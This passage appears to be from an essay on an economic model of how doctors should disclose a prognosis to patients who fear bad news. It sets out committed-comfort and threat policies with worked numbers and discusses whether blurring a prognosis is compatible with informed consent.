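Comfort also requires the doctor to commit to revealing the prognosis if the patient refuses the test. If the doctor stayed silent after a refusal, refusing would be worth √0.9275 = 0.9631 to the patient, more than any policy in the table offers, including complete silence after a bad result. The threat is necessary for every fear-avoidant patient, because at each belief about his prognosis he prefers refusing the test to taking it. Since R is concave, spreading out his beliefs after the test cannot make up the difference.

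Chen's doctor has no reason to withdraw the threat once the patient has refused the test, because he can't be treated and nothing she says will change his health. A doctor who cared about his feelings would be tempted to withdraw it.

### If the patient can stay at home

So far the patient has had to attend the consultation and listen. If he can stay away, he keeps his original beliefs and escapes the threat. The fear-avoidant patient gets 0.9631 from staying away and 0.9594 from the comfort policy, so he doesn't come. Chen proves that no policy can both attract such a patient and create any chance of treatment.

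A fear-reactive patient may come, but the doctor has to make the visit worthwhile for him. If treatment costs 0.80 and the other numbers are unchanged, the best policy depends on how hopeful the patient is at the start.

| Probability he assigns to the better prognosis | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.015 | Say nothing, since he will take the test anyway |
| 0.015 to 0.094 | Warn him before the test |
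| 0.094 to 0.283 | Blur the good message before the test |
| Above 0.283 | None works |

Chen calls the policy in the third row precautionary comfort. Suppose the patient initially puts the probability of the better prognosis at 0.2. Staying at home is worth 0.7714 to him and learning his exact prognosis at a visit is worth 0.7672, so he would stay at home if the doctor were going to tell him everything. The doctor therefore promises to give the good message to everyone with the better prognosis and to 36 percent of those with the worse one. Patients who hear it raise their probability of the better prognosis to about 0.41 and refuse the test. The rest, just over half of all patients, learn that they have the worse prognosis. Because they are fear-reactive, they then take the test and accept treatment if they are sick.

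This promise has to bind the doctor as well, because once the patient is in the room, she would do better to warn him. She must also be bound to the warning in the second row, which she has to make more precise, and so less effective, than she would like in order to get him to come. A patient who can stay away therefore gets more truthful information in some cases and more comfort in others, and a doctor who cannot keep her word loses the benefit of both.

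### Is it right to blur a prognosis?

A defender of committed comfort can argue that it doesn't deceive the patient about the odds, because he knows the rule and so interprets the good message correctly. Chen also keeps the diagnosis fully revealing, partly to respect truthful communication and informed consent.

But consent to treatment depends on the prognosis too. In the worked example, 18 of every 1,000 sick patients hear the good message although they have no chance of recovery without treatment and a 98 percent chance with it. They would accept treatment if they knew their prognosis, but the doctor, or the device that delivers her message, withholds it when they are about to decide.

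But the policy also saves 82 patients from going untreated, since nobody would take the test without it. Whether that justifies the harm to the 18 depends partly on whether they agreed to the rule. The patient accepts the test knowing the rule, but only under the threat of full disclosure. At date 1, he judges that he would be better off if he had never met the doctor.

| Measure of welfare | No consultation | Committed comfort |
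|---|---|---|
| Self 1's utility | 0.9631 | 0.9594 |
| Self 2's expected utility | 0.9275 | 0.9340 |
| Probability of ending up healthy | 0.928 | 0.967 |

The threat seems harder to defend than the comfort, because it forces painful information on someone who has just declined to learn more, only to make declining unpleasant. A patient who has refused a test might reasonably expect to be allowed to leave without hearing his prognosis, and the policy fails if he can.

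Strict honesty also has a drawback. Caplin and Eliaz note that banning distorted messages as immoral or illegal would rule out many useful schemes, and suggest that a strict humanist might object to such a ban. This objection is strongest when the only alternative to a blurred message is no test, but there are often other options. If the treatment's disutility to the patient fell from 0.82 to 0.74, for instance through better pain relief, he would take the test even with full disclosure after a bad result and no threat after a refusal, so the doctor would not have to mislead anyone about his own case.

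A doctor would also need to know a great deal to apply these policies. In the worked case, consent depends on a difference of 0.0008 in the value of the test, and the patient changes from fear-reactive to fear-avoidant when the cost of treatment rises from 0.80 to 0.82. A doctor who mistook one kind of patient for the other would either frighten him away or leave people untreated for no reason. She would also need to know the shape of φ, because Chen finds that warnings can themselves attract the patient when φ is inverse S-shaped.

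Laboratory evidence on skewed news is another reason for caution. A comforting rule like Chen's can confirm only the worse prognosis, so it is negatively skewed, and most participants in the Michigan experiments preferred positive skew. But they were choosing between mirror-image clues about a $10 prize and had no treatment to decide on.

The case for committed comfort therefore rests on theory. Evidence that patients refuse tests, or prefer some signals to others, does not show that they would respond to a promise about a later conversation. A direct experiment would offer patients the same diagnostic test under different rules for discussing their prognosis afterwards, and record who took it and who then accepted treatment. It would have to vary separately what happens to patients who refuse the test, because in the model comfort without the threat does not persuade fear-avoidant patients.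 Researchers would also have to check that patients understood and believed the rule. An ethics committee might reasonably object to keeping a real prognosis vague, so the first experiments would probably have to use invented diseases or money.
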